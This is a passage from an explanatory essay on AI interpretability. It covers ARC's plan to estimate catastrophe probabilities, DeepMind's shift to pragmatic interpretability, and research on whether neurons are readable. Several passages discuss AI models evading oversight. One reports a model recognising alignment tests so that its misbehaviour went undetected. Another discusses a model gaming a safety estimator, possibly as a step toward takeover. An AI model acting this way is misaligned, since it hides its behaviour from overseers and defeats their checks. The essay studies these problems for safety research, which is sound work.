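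If a proof couldn't rule out that the three one-in-a-million conditions always occur together, it could show only that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million. For a model that answers a billion requests a day, that bound would allow 1,000 catastrophes a day. ARC's estimate of 10<sup>−18</sup> would mean about one every 2.7 million years, but the estimate would be a trillion times too low if the conditions did always occur together.

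## Whether the difficulty is removed or moved

All the estimates ARC hopes to make about catastrophes depend on an explanation that nobody could read. Someone who accepts the irreducibility objection might say that no such explanation can exist, or that it would be useless if it did. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "no shorter explanation". They could mean that there is no shorter way to describe the weights, to predict a single output, to answer a question about many inputs, or to give a person something to understand.

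### Four readings of the objection

One version of the objection is that nobody can describe the weights in fewer bits. ARC and Gross and colleagues can accept this, because their explanations may be as large as the weights or larger. Most of the formal results about the objection concern this version, because they require an explanation to match the network on every input. Those theorems could all hold for a network whose average behaviour is easy to calculate, as it is for wide random networks.

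Another reading is that the only way to find out what a network does with one particular input is to run it. A model-sized explanation doesn't help with this. Running a simple network on one input uses each weight about once, so a program would take about as long just to read an equally large explanation. Reading it saves time only if the result covers many inputs. The cubic proof for Max-of-K saves a great deal of work across 16.8 million sequences, but it would waste the time of anyone who wanted only the answer for 12, 50, 7, 33. This limitation matters little because running a network once takes little compute.

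When the objection concerns questions about many inputs, model-sized explanations answer it in some cases, such as the cubic proof and cumulant propagation. Nobody knows whether they can do so for large trained networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives an example of what is missing. He could generate random maths problems, give them to the language model GPT-5.6 and measure the share it solves, but he couldn't predict that share by analysing how the model works.

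Christiano contrasts this with a simulation of billiard balls. The balls might gather on one side of the table when a first analysis predicted an even spread. He writes that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the surprise well enough that their calculations roughly matched the experiment. He thinks neural networks are more complex than other computations but not different in kind. Even if he is right about typical behaviour, some exact questions probably have no shortcut. Questions about Manino's logic-puzzle networks are an example, unless most computer scientists are wrong that NP and coNP differ.

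The last reading of the difficulty is that no person could hold a faithful account of the network in mind. ARC doesn't dispute this, and has stopped trying to produce an account that a person could hold in mind.

### The cost of finding an explanation

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that the difficulty has only moved. Much of it may now lie in the search for an explanation, which Gross and colleagues leave out when they measure a proof. ARC's original matching sampling principle also leaves out the search, but the train-and-explain version limits it to about as much time as training takes.

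That version therefore depends on Christiano's second bet, which he gives less than even odds of succeeding. He describes it as a hypothesis about how the effort needed to find and explain a phenomenon grows with its complexity.

The history of mathematics gives him some optimism, but it may make the bet look better than it is. Mathematicians notice patterns with the same minds they use to explain them, so they are likely to find patterns they can explain. Gradient descent keeps changes that lower the error, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. The small AlgZoo networks are a fairer comparison, and explaining them lags far behind training them.

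One commenter wrote that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, which would mean that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail, but that it had little to do with P = NP. He didn't elaborate, but there is a good reason to agree. P = NP is a claim about even the hardest cases, including puzzles that an opponent designs. ARC's explaining program only has to explain networks that training produces, and it can watch the training happen, which can narrow the search. This removes one argument that the search is impossible, but it isn't evidence that the search would take a practical amount of computation.

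ARC has at least set itself a clear standard. Christiano says it wants methods that handle larger models simply by spending more computation, and that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. AI may help people invent a method that meets this standard, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of its research. But if explaining a large model inherently takes a thousand times as much computation as training it, speeding up the research won't reduce the computation required.

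### Trust in the estimator

Some of the difficulty also moves to whoever has to trust the result. Unlike someone with a certificate, they can't rely on a checker to catch a bad explanation.

A commenter asked Christiano why a model that learns to game tests of its behaviour wouldn't learn to game the explanation instead. He replied that a test of behaviour can't distinguish two models that act identically during training, even if one would later turn on its users. A score based on how a model works could distinguish them, because it can reflect what each would do in other situations. ARC would also analyse its method assuming that the model is trying to get a good score, including when it does so as a step towards taking over.

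This explains why gaming the estimator should be harder than gaming a test, but it assumes an estimator that already gives the two models different scores. If the estimator missed some kinds of bad behaviour, training a model to lower the estimate could favour models that behave badly in those ways. ARC would have to rule this out with a proof or a very good argument about the method, and it doesn't have a method yet.

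If ARC succeeded, people could examine one method instead of every new network. That would be real progress, though they would still need to know that the developer had used the method properly. Another commenter asked whether the plan covers AIs that continue to learn after release. Each piece of advice describes one set of weights, so the explaining program would have to keep running for as long as the model kept learning.

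### A reader who still understands nothing

If both the search and the estimator worked, a person would get reliable numbers but no more insight into the network than before. One reader of *Returning to ARC* summarised the benefit as a more efficient way to answer questions that one could also ask about a black box.

For many decisions, an estimate would be enough. A developer who learns that one model is a thousand times more likely than another to cause a catastrophe can choose between them without knowing why. But an estimator can't think of the question or define the catastrophe, so somebody has to do both.

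Readable explanations sometimes reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from sparse autoencoders, which, like crosscoders, split a network's activity into features. Researchers used them to discover that language models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. An estimator could confirm this if someone already suspected it, but wouldn't have revealed it.

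### A critique of ARC's starting point

In 2024, ARC published a diagram of its research plan, with aligned AI at the top and heuristic explanations at the bottom. "Heuristic explanations" was ARC's earlier name for the reasoning behind mechanistic estimates. A commenter with a background in mathematics liked much of the research but doubted that heuristic explanations could support the rest of the plan. They compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from ideas related to cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells. Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with his own idea at the bottom. Cellular automata may well be interesting, but that doesn't show that a theory of everything should start from them.

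The commenter argued that ARC was treating several different problems as one. A better theory of when to assume independence would be useful, but it wouldn't necessarily show which of two interpretations of a network is more correct. Surprise accounting can score an explanation someone has already found, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. The commenter also wanted more tests on real networks and asked, for example, what one should assume is independent in a network that generates pictures of cats, given the random texture of their fur, but ARC had no proposal.

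Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since ARC started working on heuristic explanations, and didn't claim to have fully rebutted it. He was comfortable defending the broadest version of the approach, but thought ARC had focused too much on a very specific one. He also argued for a mathematical approach over what the commenter called "story-centric" interpretability, which had so far done very little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

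The commenter thought this standard was too demanding, because it would have denied Darwin any credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. The commenter also argued that successful theories in physics grew out of regularities people had observed in real systems. Trained networks probably have special features too, such as rough symmetries, and a theory that ignores them may be much harder to build.

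Hilton and the commenter both expected the eventual account of AI systems to be a complicated formalism, in a language that doesn't exist yet, rather than an easy story. They disagreed about whether to choose a mathematical definition of "explanation" early or let one emerge from the study of many networks. Hilton replied that ARC was already learning from toy systems, including Max-of-K.

ARC's later results support both sides. Its work on random networks produced algorithms that beat sampling, so the approach is more than a conceptual sketch. But random networks have none of the special features the commenter had in mind, and ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

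### DeepMind settles for part of an explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a different conclusion from the difficulty of explaining networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had given up its goal of reverse-engineering networks completely in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on concrete tasks.

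Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full explanation of the model to discover that the tests were misleading. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the subtracted pattern could have contained something related to misbehaviour, though they don't think it did.

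They also describe how a whole technique can look successful without being useful. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. On a practical task, recognising a concept in unfamiliar kinds of text, the autoencoders mostly did no better than simpler methods.

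Nanda and colleagues think that networks contain some legible structure, which drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. They are content to ignore the tail or bound its effects. Gross and colleagues found how difficult such bounding can be, even in a tiny transformer where the leftover noise did nothing useful. A rare dangerous behaviour could also easily come from the tail.

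Nanda and colleagues answer "Maybe?" when asked whether they are just giving up. They have given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AI safe, and they don't think safety requires complete reverse-engineering. They would still like some researchers to pursue the more ambitious goal. One critic replied that large parts of the field no longer even aspire to solve misalignment. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements.

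Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC as a backup for that case. Partial explanations may therefore be the better choice in most futures, even if ARC's plan is worth trying for the others.

### The case that neurons are readable

Both ARC and DeepMind start from the view that a complete, human-readable account is out of reach. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire challenged one of the main reasons for that view. Researchers had long believed many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that is right, looking at individual neurons reveals little.

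In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The researchers who first studied the neurons in the classifier's last layer could make sense of almost none of them. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its design, using the same data and number of weights, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

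He reports similar results for language models. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activity. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. He says models with trillions of weights look similar. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

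Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one job and took on related ones step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The jobs look unrelated only to someone who hasn't seen the steps in between. He warns that his percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as a single job.

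His colleagues followed the essay with more systematic tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. They found that:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in these blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.
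- Given an AI-written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found partial support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

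Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that MLP neurons use superposition, because it would create too much interference. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. If she is right, the neurons could be readable even though the signals between them are not.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

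Many researchers were enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, but the sceptics included people from several of the groups discussed here. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites MIT Technology Review as reporting that Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata accepted that his result was not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

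Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because a person could know what nearly every neuron does without knowing how the neurons work together. ARC understood five neurons in its 432-weight network, for example, but not how they worked together.

The number of neurons involved is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same measurements also make the Goodfire result look less striking. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active block of neurons untouched, and counting that block raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about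 18%.

If every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had an accurate 20-word description, the descriptions of its about 1.3 million neurons would fill around 270 books of 100,000 words each. The descriptions needed to follow a single token would fill 57 books. Nobody could keep all of that in mind, but a person could look up any neuron and understand its description, which they couldn't do with the parts of ARC's advice.

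The same 270 books would take up about 300 times less space than the model's 27 billion weights at 16 bits each. A completely faithful description of that size would be strong evidence against the irreducibility objection, even in its first sense, which concerns describing the weights. But the books wouldn't be faithful, because they leave out the attention layers and the exact strengths of the connections. A simulation that repairs 73% of the damage from one missing neuron could also go badly wrong if it had to replace hundreds of thousands of neurons at once.

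It would still be too early to abandon readable accounts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. DeepMind's team wants practical results like these, which don't require a complete explanation. A program looking for structure to put in its advice might also do better starting from a readable list of parts than from raw weights.

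Much depends on which inputs the descriptions cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has tested, and asks for experiments with gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that detects "do it yourself" in ordinary text could do something different on these inputs. The rare failures that ARC wants to estimate may depend on inputs of this kind.
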